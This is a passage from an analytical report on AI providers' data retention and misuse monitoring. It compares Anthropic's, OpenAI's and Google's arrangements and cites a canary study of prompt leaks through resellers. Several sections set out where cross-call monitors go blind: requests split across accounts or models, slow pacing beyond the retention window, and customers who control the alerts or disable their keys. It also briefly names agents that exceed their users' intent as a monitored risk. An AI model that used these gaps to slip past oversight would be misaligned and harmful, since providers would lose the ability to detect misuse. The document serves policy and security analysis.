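Surveys can collect information that never reaches a provider's servers. The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they have used AI in producing goods or services during the past two weeks. Appel and colleagues report that 9.7% said yes in early August 2025, up from 3.7% in autumn 2023. In the information sector, about one in four did. These figures include firms that use cloud platforms, zero retention or another company's models, all of which the Economic Index misses, but they don't show what the firms used AI for.

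Anthropic started a survey in April 2026 and linked the answers of about 9,700 users to samples of their sessions. Managers made up 23% of respondents, but management tasks accounted for only 4% of sessions. They seem to use Claude mostly for other things, so anyone who guessed users' jobs from their sessions would have missed most of the managers.

The survey isn't representative, because people chose whether to answer and Anthropic left out infrequent users. It also covered sessions from Claude.ai and Anthropic's own agent tools, not from the products that API customers build. A similar survey of those customers could ask what their software does with the model's output. Most would probably have no reason to hide this, but a company planning a secret bid would be unlikely to mention it.

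An organisation may share more about its use of AI internally than with its provider. Qazinform's *Using Claude at work?* describes tools that Anthropic released in October 2026 for customers of Claude Enterprise, its product for large organisations. One groups a sample of a team's conversations by type of work. Another surveys employees about which tasks Claude helps with and what would slow down or stop without it, which comes close to asking about end use. The organisation's administrators receive the results, and Anthropic said it accesses the survey data only as necessary to operate the service.

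## Privacy and competitive reasons for limiting what providers see

If a provider did work out from the 40 calls that the company was planning a takeover, a leak from the provider could ruin the bid, even though the company had done nothing wrong. Customers like this one may object to a provider storing their text, letting its staff read it, or having software analyse it, and a provider can do some of these without the others. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that even under zero data retention, the provider analyses the text before discarding it. A good argument against storing text may therefore not apply to analysing it.

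### Duties of confidentiality

Law firms, hospitals and banks hold information about other people, and they have duties to those people. Their argument goes like this:

1. A firm must control who has access to certain information.
2. A provider that stores the firm's prompts, or lets its staff read them, gains access to that information.
3. The firm can't supervise the provider's staff as it supervises its own.
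4. So the firm should not send such information to a provider that stores or reads it.

Customers raised concerns like these with Anthropic after June 2026, when it began keeping prompts and answers for its most capable models for 30 days. Many customers work under rules about who may see privileged legal material, drug-safety reports or non-public information, and they wanted their own trained and cleared staff to do any reviewing. Customers also said that a new holder of their data creates work for them even if nobody there opens a file, because they have to tell all their clients about the new vendor, update contracts, and meet internal rules on storage and audits.

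Banks have a further reason to limit what providers see, because their supervisors hold them responsible for work they hand to outside companies. Anthropic consulted every US bank that regulators class as globally important. One industry group that took part says its members wanted to settle who holds the data and the encryption keys, what automated review can access, and when, if ever, a person may look at the data.

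Privacy law restricts sharing data with AI providers less than some commentators suggest. The EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, covers personal data, not trade secrets as such, and lets companies use outside processors under contract. The main US health privacy law, HIPAA, has a similar arrangement for vendors. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* therefore overstates the legal point when it reports that financial, health and legal firms couldn't adopt the models because storing proprietary data violates the GDPR and other privacy rules. In Global Security Mag's *Palantir, Nvidia and Booz Allen restrict AI models over data security concerns*, the security consultant John Strand compares the complaints to the outcry that eventually died down after companies first moved their data to Microsoft's and Google's clouds. He adds that organisations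 often have to keep activity records for audits anyway.

Anthropic's safeguards address part of the concern. According to JetStream Security's *AI Advisory*, only a small group of approved reviewers can open flagged data, their tools block copying, and each access is recorded in a log that nobody can alter. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless it is needed for a safety investigation or legal reasons.

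Those exceptions are a problem for law firms. If a firm has promised a client to destroy all copies of a document when a case ends, it can't guarantee that the provider will destroy its copy. Letting an outsider read legal advice can also weaken the client's claim to keep it out of court. A firm's duties to its clients are therefore a strong reason to keep the provider's staff from reading the text, and a good reason to keep the stored copy under the firm's control, but they rarely require that no copy exist.

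### Trade secrets

Other customers worry about the provider itself. OpenAI and Anthropic sell programming tools and other products, so a software company that sends them its code may be sending it to a competitor. The provider could train a model on any code it keeps, and that model might later help the customer's rivals. The provider could also learn the customer's plans by reading the code. The customer would be unlikely to discover either, so it has a reason to hold back its most valuable work.

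Several large companies have apparently limited what AI providers can see. The Information's *Anthropic Data Fears Prompt Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen to Restrict Model* first reported this on 14 September 2026, and other outlets summarised it. According to Infobae's *Nvidia, Palantir y más empresas le están cerrando la puerta* (2026), Nvidia limited Claude Fable to less sensitive projects, such as open-source software, and favoured its own Nemotron models for core work such as tracking its supply chain. Palantir, which sells data-analysis software, left Fable out of its products until Anthropic accepted binding zero-retention terms. It kept offering OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, under agreements that include such terms. The drug maker Novo Nordisk set limits to keep its operating data out of commercial models, and the defence contractor Northrop Grumman mainly used open models on separate internal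 networks.

News accounts differ slightly on how Booz Allen Hamilton, a consulting firm that works for the US government, limited its use of Anthropic's models. CNA's *Palantir, Nvidia curb AI model use over data fears, The Information reports* describes a ban on employees using Anthropic's commercial model for proprietary cybersecurity work. Infobae describes a restriction on using Fable in the security software Booz Allen supplies to clients, for fear that the model might absorb the underlying code.

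All of this comes from one report that relied on unnamed people, and the companies did not immediately answer Reuters' questions, so the summaries add no independent confirmation. Some of the firms also benefit from the story, since Nvidia makes models that compete with Anthropic's and Palantir was negotiating over terms. Still, giving up one of the most capable models puts a company at a disadvantage, so a company that does so is probably more worried than one that only complains.

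Both providers reply that they don't train on business customers' data unless the customer agrees. Anthropic says it never has and never will. Customers who believe this have no reason to fear training, though the provider could still learn their plans. But the promise only limits what a provider does with text it still has, and customers can't check from outside whether the provider keeps it. The June change also showed customers that a provider can revise its terms, which is presumably why Palantir asked for a guarantee that Anthropic could not revoke. CNA also mentions claims that OpenAI may have trained on user data to help solve a mathematical problem. A customer with valuable code may act on these claims even without proof.

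Infobae points out that even without the text, the timing, frequency and type of a company's requests can be revealing. If the bidder's finance team normally makes 50 calls a week and suddenly makes 2,000, mostly on long documents, the provider can tell that something unusual is happening, even if it has deleted every document. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns* reports that OpenAI uses such data to understand how people use its services, and that Anthropic aggregates and anonymises it. Customers still complained that they didn't know exactly what the companies collect.

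### What happened to two million bait prompts

The simplest argument for zero retention is that thieves can't steal a prompt the provider has already deleted. A large experiment in 2026 seems at first to support this argument.

HD Moore, chief research officer at the security firm Dragos, and a team of researchers sent nearly two million prompts to AI services between July and November. Each contained a canary, which is bait that no legitimate system would use, such as a secret web address or a login key for an AWS account that the researchers controlled. Each canary went into only one request to one provider, so if anybody later opened the address or tried the key, the researchers could identify the request and its route. They also sent otherwise identical requests to the same model through different resellers. If someone used a canary sent by one route but not one sent by another, the leak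 probably came from the reseller rather than the model's host.

Dragos published the results on 19 November. *Dragos Canary Study* (McDaniel, 2026) describes about 2,000 routes from customer to model, several hundred of which ran through a system that nobody could identify. One router was passing requests to an undisclosed marketplace. At least three hosting providers had break-ins they didn't know about until the researchers told them.

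Thieves took a couple of hundred AWS keys from the prompts and used them for tens of thousands of requests, in some cases within hours. UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains* adds that they tried to switch on AI models in the researchers' accounts and create new users to get back in. Resellers on one marketplace could use ordinary logging features to read and keep customers' prompts, according to Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof*.

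Zero retention gave little protection on some routes. Systems belonging to a Chinese AI laboratory opened the secret web addresses in more than half of the requests sent to its models from July to October. For requests marked "no data collection" or zero retention, the share was about two-thirds. Requests sent through some US hosting companies that resold the laboratory's models led to the same visits. McDaniel notes that automated visitors typically came two or three days after a request, so somebody had kept at least the address. Techno-Science's *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers* describes a visit from China 24 days after a request.

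A visit shows that somebody had part of the prompt, but not what they wanted it for. A host could also read every prompt and never touch the bait, so the method finds only a minimum number of leaks. The results also don't show that every provider leaks. Moore advises customers who can't run models themselves to deal directly with a major provider rather than rely on routers' standard pools of hosts.

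The break-ins are weaker evidence for zero retention than they first appear. One provider had rejected some of the stolen requests before any model ran, and Moore concluded that the thieves were copying data as it entered the provider's systems. A thief in that position doesn't need stored prompts. The saving from zero retention depends on how long a thief stays:

| Time the thief has access | Prompts exposed with zero retention | Prompts exposed with 30-day retention |
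|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1 day's worth | 31 days' worth |
| 30 days | 30 days' worth | 60 days' worth |
| 120 days | 120 days' worth | 150 days' worth |

The earliest break-in that Dragos found began in mid-July, and people were still using planted keys and links in November. Over four months, 30-day retention would have exposed only about a quarter more text than zero retention. The difference would be far greater in a short break-in. In long ones, sending prompts through fewer companies and removing passwords from them first helps more than eliminating retention.

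Providers still keep account records under zero retention. TechRadar's *I'm a cybersecurity professional, here's why I'm preparing for an AI data* describes a breach at a company that analysed data for OpenAI. The breach exposed the names, email addresses and browser details of some API users.

Stored records give thieves more to take, but they also make stolen API keys easier to spot. Strand calls logging a basic part of security.

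Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* reports that OpenRouter dropped three hosting companies after the study. OpenRouter also suspended the zero-retention eligibility of 125 of its listed model services until they pass a check, some only as a precaution. It plans to send its own canaries. Customers can do the same, and this is one of the few ways to test a privacy promise from outside.

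### The power to search conversations

The arguments so far concern leaks and rivals. A broader one concerns what a provider, or somebody with power over it, could do with a monitor that works exactly as intended:

1. Software that can find people working on one kind of project can find people working on another, once somebody changes the question.
2. Somebody may want to change it, in order to find a journalist's source, the organisers of a strike or a company that is about to make a bid.
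3. The people whose conversations the software searched would probably never know.
4. So providers should limit how much they can search, even if every search they run today is a good one.

In Global Security Mag, Donald McFarlane, a board member of the security firm Xcape, compares a provider to someone who looks after another person's goods, an arrangement lawyers call bailment. On this view, the provider may use the data for the agreed purpose but must not "retain, repurpose, sell, or disclose it beyond that purpose".

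The first premise is well supported. *Magnet*, the monitor that keeps an inventory for each user, needs only a new list of components to look for a new kind of project. Anthropic's staff can trace results from its usage statistics system to individual accounts when they investigate safety problems. The second premise is a prediction about people and governments. It matters even if it is unlikely to come true in any one year, because a provider's records may cover a great many people.

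A promise not to analyse conversations does not remove this power, because the model has to process every prompt and the provider could start searching new traffic at any time. But the provider cannot search old prompts it did not keep. If a government orders it to name everyone who asked about a strike in the past 30 days, it will have no text to search. The argument therefore supports short storage and fixed, published search questions more than it supports rejecting all analysis.

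Unlike business customers, private individuals mostly can't bargain over such terms. Anthropic left its consumer plans out of the June change because it already kept those conversations. Axios notes that OpenAI's zero-retention controls don't apply to ChatGPT's free and personal paid plans. Yet conversations in personal accounts are more likely to cover health, politics or marriage than API calls from a script that checks invoices.

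### When competitors ask for less

Even a provider that agrees with none of these arguments may limit what it sees, because customers can switch to a competitor. Anthropic wrote in an August 2026 risk report that 30-day retention would be unpopular and would "pose real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)".

On 19 August, about a week later, OpenAI instead presented zero retention as a benefit that it intended to keep offering. It said that protecting customers' health data, business plans and research helps them meet regulations and preserve their competitive advantage. Without naming Anthropic, it added that "some recent frontier-model deployments" had required customers to let their provider keep sensitive content, and that this conflicted with many organisations' obligations.

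A provider that requires customers to accept data retention can lose business to a rival that doesn't. Suppose two providers have 1,000 business customers each, and 100 customers of each refuse to accept retention. If only one provider requires it, that provider can lose its 100 reluctant customers to the other. If both require it, either could drop the requirement, keep its own 100 and win another 100 from its rival. So each provider does better commercially without the requirement, whatever the other does, even if both believe retention would catch more misuse. Much of the harm from the misuse they miss falls on people who are customers of neither. A law could impose the requirement on both providers, while an agreement between them on terms of sale might raise antitrust problems.

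Events fit this pattern fairly well. By mid-September, Anthropic was offering some customers a way to hold the logs themselves. Competition was probably not the only cause. Anthropic worked on the change with more than 100 customers, and their objections might have been enough without pressure from OpenAI. Steven Swift, who runs the security firm Suzu Labs, told Global Security Mag that AI companies had little to gain from true zero retention, and that customers who insisted on it would probably get stuck with older models. But Palantir was already selling GPT-6 Astra on zero-retention terms.

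Customers can also avoid a provider's scrutiny by running an open model on their own machines. Strand's company does this for its most sensitive work, so no provider sees those calls. If a provider demands to see more and 100 of its 1,000 customers switch to their own machines, it learns more about the 900 who stay but can no longer see what the other 100 do. People who intend harm have more reason to leave than most. The demand works best when the provider's model is much better than anything customers could run themselves.

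### The case for seeing more

Privacy protections also cover customers who mean harm. For example, scientists at the biology research platform that Anthropic closed in May 2026 kept reaching Claude through partners with zero retention. Most customers who complain about retention are honest, but a provider that exempts them needs another way to keep dishonest customers from getting the exemption.

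Limited visibility can also be convenient for the provider. *To Implement AI Responsibly, Third-Party Deployments Must Require Safeguards* (Center for American Progress, 2024) reviewed the published policies of six AI companies and found that rules for products built on their APIs often came with little enforcement. The paper attributes this partly to providers' lack of contact with end users. Users who received a harmful answer from Snapchat's chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's model, reported it to Snapchat, and OpenAI didn't require Snapchat to pass the report on. A company that is breaking a provider's rules also has no incentive to report itself. The paper concluded that providers could not know whether the companies building on their models were following the rules.

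A provider in that position can publish a strict policy, collect its fees and, when something goes wrong, truthfully say that it had no way of knowing. This is a poor excuse if the provider chose the arrangement that kept it ignorant. Providers now monitor API traffic much more closely than the report describes, but they can still make this excuse wherever they agree to see less.

Defenders of privacy can answer that a provider may be responsible for taking reasonable precautions without having to read its customers' work. The institute's proposals partly support them. It asked for a way for end users to report problems to the provider, safety filters that are on by default, public statistics on violations, and better instructions for customers. None of these requires a provider to store everybody's prompts. For example, a report button in Snapchat could send OpenAI only the conversation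 a user chose to report.

But such reports work only if an end user sees something wrong and has a reason to report it. The takeover script has no end user. In the Cambodian romance scam, the scammers were the ones using ChatGPT, and their targets may not have known that an AI model was involved. Cases like these, in which nobody outside the operation can see enough to complain, are the strongest argument for examining a customer's calls together.

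### Storing, reading and analysing

*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* argues that anyone who sends private data to an AI service deserves to know where and for how long the company stores it, and what the company does with it. Privacy and competitive reasons for limiting what providers see relate to these questions in different ways.

| Reason | Against storage by the provider | Against reading by its staff | Against automated analysis |
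|---|---|---|---|
| Legal confidentiality | Fairly strong, though a firm may store the text itself | Very strong | Weak |
| Trade secrets | Strong if the customer doubts the provider's promises | Strong | Moderate, because results can reveal plans |
| Theft | Strong for short break-ins, weaker for long ones | Some, because staff can steal too | Weak unless the provider keeps the results |
| The power to search | Strong | Weak, because software does the searching | Strong against open-ended searches |

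The table has no row for competition because competition explains why a provider agrees to see less but doesn't show that it should. A provider would feel the same pressure to offer zero retention if customers wanted it for bad reasons.

The most widely shared objection is to the provider's staff reading customers' requests. But without staff review, the provider loses a way to clear false alarms that software can't, and nearly all the flags from a cross-call monitor are likely to be false alarms. The customer could review them instead. A bank's own employees may be better placed to judge whether a strange request was legitimate, since they can ask the colleague who sent it. They are poorly placed if the bank itself is the problem, because a compliance team is unlikely to report its own board to an AI company.

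The case against automated analysis is weak for ordinary checks of single calls. The provider's computers must process the prompt to answer it, so a classifier that briefly examines the same text and keeps nothing adds very little exposure. Even under zero retention, OpenAI keeps images that its automated checks flag as possible child sexual abuse material so that staff can review and report them, because US law requires providers to report such material.

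Analysis across calls is harder to defend on these grounds because the monitor has to keep some record of earlier calls, though not necessarily their full text. *Magnet*'s inventory, for example, could store a row of digits for each user and discard the conversations. This would hardly reassure the bidder, because a row showing that the same customer has collected a competitor's accounts, loans and contracts comes close to revealing a planned takeover, which a single translated contract clause would barely hint at. Such records need more protection as monitors get better at working out users' purposes.

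## Data retention and monitoring on records the customer holds

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each reached nearly the same compromise over the records that cross-call monitors need. The customer keeps the records, software searches them automatically, and the provider's staff receive only a safety signal, a short alert that might give a category and severity but none of the text.

### Four separate promises

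Customers may take "zero data retention" to mean that the provider won't store their text, train models on it, let staff read it or analyse it with software. A provider that kept the takeover script's 40 calls for 30 days, ran a monitor over them and then deleted them would have stored and analysed the text, even if it never trained on it or let anyone read it. Business Standard notes that a company can truthfully say it doesn't train on customers' data and still keep that data after answering.

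The provider does not promise to refrain from analysing the text under any of the arrangements below. The table leaves out training because every arrangement includes a promise not to train on the text without permission.

| Arrangement | Does the provider store the text? | Can its staff read it? | What does software check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, zero retention | No, with exceptions | No, with exceptions | Each interaction alone |
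| Anthropic, older zero retention | No, with exceptions | Only what an exception lets it keep | Each request alone |
| Anthropic, 30-day retention | Yes | A few approved reviewers, mainly if software flags it | Requests together |
| OpenAI, Private Safety Processing | No, or only under the customer's key | No | Related interactions together |
| Anthropic, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | No, the customer does | No | Requests together |

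Even the promise not to store text has exceptions. Anthropic's *API and data retention* lists many, and OpenAI and Google have their own.

| Exception to zero retention | What the provider may keep | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected child abuse images (OpenAI) | The images, for staff to review and report | Not stated |
| Conversations that safety systems flag (Anthropic) | Prompts and answers | Up to 2 years |
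| Batches of requests (Anthropic) | The whole job | 29 days |
| Code that the model runs (Anthropic) | Data in the container where it ran | Up to 30 days |
| Uploaded files (Anthropic) | The files | Until they expire or the customer deletes them |
| Templates for structured answers (Anthropic) | The template only | Up to 24 hours after last use |
| Answers that draw on Google Search (Google) | Some search queries derived from the prompt | Up to 3 days |
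| Answers that draw on Google Maps (Google) | Prompts, context and answers | 30 days |

The bidder could lose the protection if an engineer sent all 40 calls as one discounted overnight batch to save money. Anthropic would then have a complete record for 29 days, with the calls already grouped. The exception for flagged conversations would not itself give Anthropic any record, because no single call in the takeover log raised a flag.

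### Why a check that forgets can't compare

Under the older arrangement, software scores each call and the provider deletes the text, leaving no earlier text to compare with the next call. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, says in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that a system can detect behaviour over time only if it retains some information.

That memory could consist of scores instead of text. Anthropic keeps its safety classifiers' results even under zero retention, so it can notice a customer whose requests keep setting off the same classifier. Scores help much less when every piece looks harmless. The takeover script would leave 40 entries marked "no flag", and so would 40 questions about a student's homework. A provider that kept only scores also couldn't recheck old requests. If it learned in July how a new kind of misuse worked, it could search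 stored text from June for signs of that misuse, but it couldn't find them in June's scores.

Keeping only flagged text has a similar weakness, because it loses the calls that classifiers missed, and finding those is the main reason to compare calls. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS stores only flagged traffic, for up to 30 days, for most of the OpenAI models on its Bedrock service.

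A customer's choice of models can also leave gaps in the record. AWS retains calls to Claude Fable 5 but not calls to Claude Opus 4.8, even within the same project. If the takeover script sent the filing and the loan documents to Fable, but sent the contract clause and the table to Opus because Opus cost less, AWS would keep only the filing and the loan documents.

How long a provider keeps the text also affects what it can infer. If the script sent one call a week, a monitor covering the last 30 days would never include more than five of the 40 calls at once. At the likelihood ratio of 1.5 used earlier, five independent calls raise the probability of a bid to about 0.08%, while all 40 would raise it to 99.9%. Help Net Security observed that Anthropic argued for storing data "for a meaningful period of time" but never argued that 30 days was the right period.

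### From June to November 2026

Anthropic's 30-day retention requirement took effect on 9 June 2026 and applies to its Covered Models, currently versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of Claude Fable and Claude Mythos. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards, particularly for cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives espionage and data extortion as examples of misuse that the company's classifiers can detect only across many requests.

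Under the new rule, some Bedrock customers turned on a setting called "provider_data_share" to use the models. On 12 June, AWS announced that Anthropic had asked it to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users, citing a US export control directive (InfoQ, 2026). Fable later returned to Bedrock, but AWS now describes the setting as obsolete and shares no customer content with the models' developers.

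OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing on 19 August. Microsoft and Databricks were among the early testers, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. OpenAI planned to start the wider rollout and publish a technical white paper in September.

The day after the preview, Sholto Douglas, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, wrote that the company was building something similar. According to The Stack, he said that unusual activity is much easier to detect "over hours or days of behaviour" and that the two companies had reached the same solution.

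Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on 1 September. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero retention, an exception that lasts until the end of December on Bedrock. Anthropic was therefore willing to let these customers use its most capable public models for up to four months without the stored records it had called essential in August. It may have judged that established companies posed little risk, or that losing them would cost too much.

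Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that customers who use Fable and Mythos must still keep prompts and answers for 30 days, but can now do so in their own cloud accounts. The public beta opened on 23 November, after private tests with Bridgewater, Salesforce and Stripe.

### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works

Anthropic's documentation and news accounts of the beta describe a process with five steps:

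1. The customer's software sends a call from a workspace that the customer has set up for the system. Anthropic's usual real-time checks still apply.
2. After the model answers, the system writes an encrypted record to the customer's own storage at Amazon or Google and promptly deletes any temporary copy. The record, which Anthropic calls Sealed Safety Data, can include the prompt, the answer and the model's reasoning.
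3. Automated software scans a rolling window of these records for serious misuse, stolen credentials, and agents that go beyond what their users intended.
4. If it finds a likely problem, it creates a Safety Case, which gives the category of harm, the status of the case and the identifiers of the flagged transcripts, but no prompts or answers.
5. The customer's security team collects the case, reviews the transcripts and reports back to Anthropic.

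The customer has seven days to respond to a flag, according to Abdullahi in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*. In September, Anthropic said only that flags would go directly to customers. In November, Jon Turow, who leads safeguards for Anthropic's most advanced models, said Anthropic would also get an alert, but without access to the related data. The alert makes a big difference when a customer has something to hide, because otherwise nobody outside the customer's company would learn of the flag.

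The customer's staff can't read the sealed records directly either, according to Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026). One likely reason is that the records can contain the model's reasoning, which competitors have tried to extract from other models. To investigate a case, the customer's security team may have to look up the flagged transcripts in its own logs. If the customer kept no readable logs, the team might know which transcript had a problem but not what the problem was.

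Anthropic may also rely mainly on the customer's report to learn whether a flag was correct. Pogorelec reports that neither Anthropic nor the cloud companies use the stored conversations to train classifiers. Anthropic can count false positives and adjust the software if customers send careful reports, but it learns little about false positives or recall if they merely close each case.

The system covers only calls through Anthropic's main message interface. It doesn't cover uploaded files, code-execution containers or sessions with Anthropic's hosted agents, and it doesn't accept new batch jobs. Anthropic doesn't charge for it, but customers must pay their cloud company for storage and staff the reviews themselves.

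### How Private Safety Processing works

In OpenAI's system, a customer with zero retention keeps the text on infrastructure that the customer controls. OpenAI is also developing an option in which it stores the text, encrypted with a key that the customer controls and OpenAI's staff do not have. In either case, automated systems look for patterns across related interactions.

When they find one, the customer receives a full alert and OpenAI receives only its category and severity. OpenAI can use these to decide whether to take action against the account. Its staff still can't open the text, but the customer can choose to send it to appeal or explain.

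A safety signal like this contains very little information. If there were ten categories and four levels of severity (invented numbers), OpenAI could receive only 40 different alerts. A security firm testing a bank's defences with permission and a gang breaking into the same bank might both produce "cyber, high". There would presumably be no category for takeovers, so the bidder's 40 calls would produce no alert.

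The loss of detail matters most when false alarms are common. Suppose only 2% of a monitor's flags are correct, as in the earlier example with one misuser among 1,000 customers. Of 50 alerts, 49 would be mistakes, and OpenAI's staff would have no text they could use to clear them. They could wait for customers to appeal, but by then a suspension might have stopped an honest customer's business. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted in August that OpenAI hadn't explained how it would handle false positives.

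Gogia thinks the architecture is feasible because security companies have worked from derived measurements for a generation. The hard part, in Gogia's view, is verifying what a signal means. In August, Gogia saw a real difference between the companies. Anthropic wanted enough text to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the provider to hold the alert. By November, Anthropic was offering much the same division to customers who chose its new system.

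The announcements leave out several facts an outsider would need to judge these systems. OpenAI's preview doesn't explain how the software decides that two interactions are related, how long the customer must keep them, or where the software runs. Anthropic's September announcement doesn't give the length of the rolling window. Turow mentioned "occasional 15-minute scans", but that could refer to how long a scan takes or how much traffic it covers. Neither announcement gives recall or false positive rates.

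### What a customer's key controls

Even when a customer holds the encryption key, the provider's software can still read the customer's text, because it has to decrypt a record to scan it. The key mainly lets the customer log each use of the key and withdraw permission. According to Anthropic's *Customer-managed encryption keys*, Anthropic can no longer decrypt the data it stores for a customer within about an hour of the customer disabling its key, and it can't recover the data if the customer deletes the key.

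The model needs readable text too, so customers otherwise have to trust the provider to keep its staff out.

In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, an engineer who leads work on private infrastructure at OpenAI, proposes technical guarantees such as confidential computing and remote attestation. In confidential computing, a processor runs a program in a protected area that the machine's operator can't inspect. In remote attestation, the machine sends cryptographic evidence of which program it is running. With both, a customer could confirm that a detector outputs only a category and a severity before letting it read anything.

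Tetali lists software updates among the unsolved problems. A provider has to change its detector as misuse changes, but each new version could send out more data than the last. Customers would have to inspect every update or trust somebody else to do it. OpenAI is also running early tests of private inference, which would hide prompts and answers from the company while its models process them.

### What Google counts as zero retention

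Google uses the same label for an arrangement in which a log exists for up to a month. Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"* sets different rules for three groups of models:

| Models | What Google may log | For how long | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most Google models | Prompts, if a classifier finds suspicious activity | Up to 90 days | Authorised Google staff |
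| Google's frontier models, currently a version of Gemini 4 Argon for cybersecurity | Prompts and answers | Up to 30 days | Google staff, unless the customer has a negotiated master agreement |
| Advanced models from Anthropic and OpenAI | All prompts and answers | Up to 30 days | Authorised Google staff, if software flags them |

Customers with a master agreement are by default exempt from the logging in the first row. For frontier models, Google stores the log "inside the customer's environment". Google considers this consistent with zero retention for these customers because its staff have no right to review the text. But the logs aren't encrypted with the customer's own key, so the customer can't use that key to cut off access, an option OpenAI and Anthropic offer.

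Google also turns the frontier models' logs into what it calls anonymised shingles. In computing, shingles are short, overlapping runs of words or characters that software uses to find texts with passages in common. They would reveal a template that someone had sent 500 times. Shingles alone would probably not link the bidder's filing summary to its translated clause, because the two share almost no words.

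How much of a call is retained can therefore depend on which company sold access to the model. If a customer uses GPT-6 Astra directly from OpenAI with zero retention, OpenAI keeps none of the text, apart from the exceptions. On Google Cloud, the same prompts stay in a log for up to 30 days unless OpenAI approves an exemption.

### When the customer is the wrongdoer

Customer-held records work best when the customer and the provider both want to stop the misuse. If a thief uses an API key stolen from a bank, the bank can check a flagged transcript, see that none of its employees sent it, and cancel the key. The bank and the provider also both want to catch an employee who breaks the rules or an agent that gets into a database nobody asked it to open. Anthropic built its system to find these problems, among others.

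Monitoring on records the customer holds works much less well if the customer's management is behind the misuse. The alert then warns the people responsible, who also write the report on it. They would presumably call the work legitimate, just as an honest customer would.

Anthropic's investigation of the biology research platform in May 2026 began with a clue in the text of a blocked request, which referred to supposedly civilian research at a military institute. An alert reading "biology, high" would have omitted that clue, and the platform's own developers would have had little reason to point it out.

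The provider still knows who the customer is and how many alerts the account has produced, and it may receive tips from outside. Repeated severe biology alerts from a travel agency would look suspicious even if the provider couldn't read the text behind them, but the same alerts from a vaccine company would be almost impossible to interpret without that text. Both providers limit these arrangements to eligible customers, which should keep out many obvious wrongdoers, but a respectable company can also misuse a model.

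A guilty customer could also disable its key so that the monitor could no longer read old records. That would be suspicious, and the customer would probably lose access to the models, since Anthropic's API rejects requests to Fable 5 from organisations that don't meet the retention requirement. But cutting off the account would not help Anthropic find out what the customer had done with the answers.

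Anthropic may have another way to investigate, because its general rules allow it to keep flagged prompts and answers for up to two years even under zero retention. The rules make no explicit exception for the new system. This seems to conflict with Turow's statement that Anthropic can't access the data behind an alert. Both could be true if the rule covers only what the real-time checks flag before the text leaves Anthropic's servers, but *API and data retention* doesn't explain how to reconcile them.

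### One project in several stores

Suppose the bidder and two advisers each have an account with their own storage and keys, and each sends one slightly unusual request. In the earlier example of a cross-account monitor, three related conversations that scored 0.4 each were enough to trigger a review. If software scans each store separately, each scan finds a total of only 0.4 and raises no alert, so there are no safety signals to share afterwards.

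Both companies gave misuse across accounts as a reason to look beyond single calls. OpenAI mentioned bad actors who "coordinate across accounts", and Anthropic wanted to correlate data "across time and accounts". Neither company explained in its announcement how the software would compare records that belong to different customers. A large customer's accounts could presumably share one store, which would let the software compare records within that customer but not between the bidder and its lawyers.

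A provider could copy data less revealing than the text, such as embeddings or shingles, to a central index. It could then group conversations from different stores, but part of the record would leave the customer's control. An embedding is useful for matching only because it contains information about what the text means, so a bank might object to exporting it almost as strongly as to exporting the text.

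The practical loss may be fairly small for now. The distillation campaigns Anthropic uncovered used thousands of fraudulent accounts, and probably few of those accounts would have qualified for an arrangement designed for large enterprises. Ordinary accounts don't have these protections, and Anthropic can still compare their traffic wherever it keeps the text. The loss would grow if the company extended the arrangement to smaller customers, or if more misuse came through stolen corporate credentials.

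Software companies that build on Claude create the opposite problem, because one store may hold the work of many clients. Anthropic says it is working to support such products. If the bidder used a legal-software firm, a Safety Case might go to that firm, which could identify the client who sent the request. Anthropic would know only that one of the firm's clients or employees had done something that matched a category.

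### When the cloud platform runs the monitor

On Bedrock, and on the version of Claude that Google manages, the cloud company operates the safeguards and all the data stays within its environment. The customer may also store its records with the same company. A bank that uses Claude on Bedrock and keeps its sealed records in Amazon's S3 storage controls the account and the key, but the text stays on Amazon's machines throughout.

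Under this arrangement, the company that built the model does not hold the evidence of how people use it. Turow described the detector as Anthropic's software running at the cloud service, and said that Anthropic receives an alert. In Pogorelec's account, the entire data flow remains with the cloud company, which leaves it unclear whether Anthropic receives alerts from Bedrock. If it doesn't, Anthropic could supply the software that searches for misuse without ever learning what it found.

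Google Cloud's and Anthropic's documents also conflict. Google Cloud says customers must share Fable 5 data with Anthropic for abuse monitoring, while Anthropic says data retained on Google's Agent Platform stays in the cloud provider's environment. One of the documents may be out of date, as AWS's data-sharing setting was after June. Until the companies reconcile them, a customer can't be sure from them which company holds the record of its calls.

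A cloud company that hosts several developers' models could in principle compare a customer's calls to all of them. But AWS stores all Fable traffic and only flagged traffic for most OpenAI models. If the bidder sent filings to Fable and translations to one of those OpenAI models, AWS could compare the filings only with the translations that had been flagged.

AWS also has less evidence if the same customer makes other calls directly to Anthropic. Anthropic might already have investigated one of the customer's accounts without AWS knowing. When AWS suspects a violation, it emails the address on the account to ask how the customer uses the service, and it may suspend a customer who doesn't reply. If the customer replies, AWS has to decide whether to believe the explanation.

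## Identity checks, declared uses and contract terms

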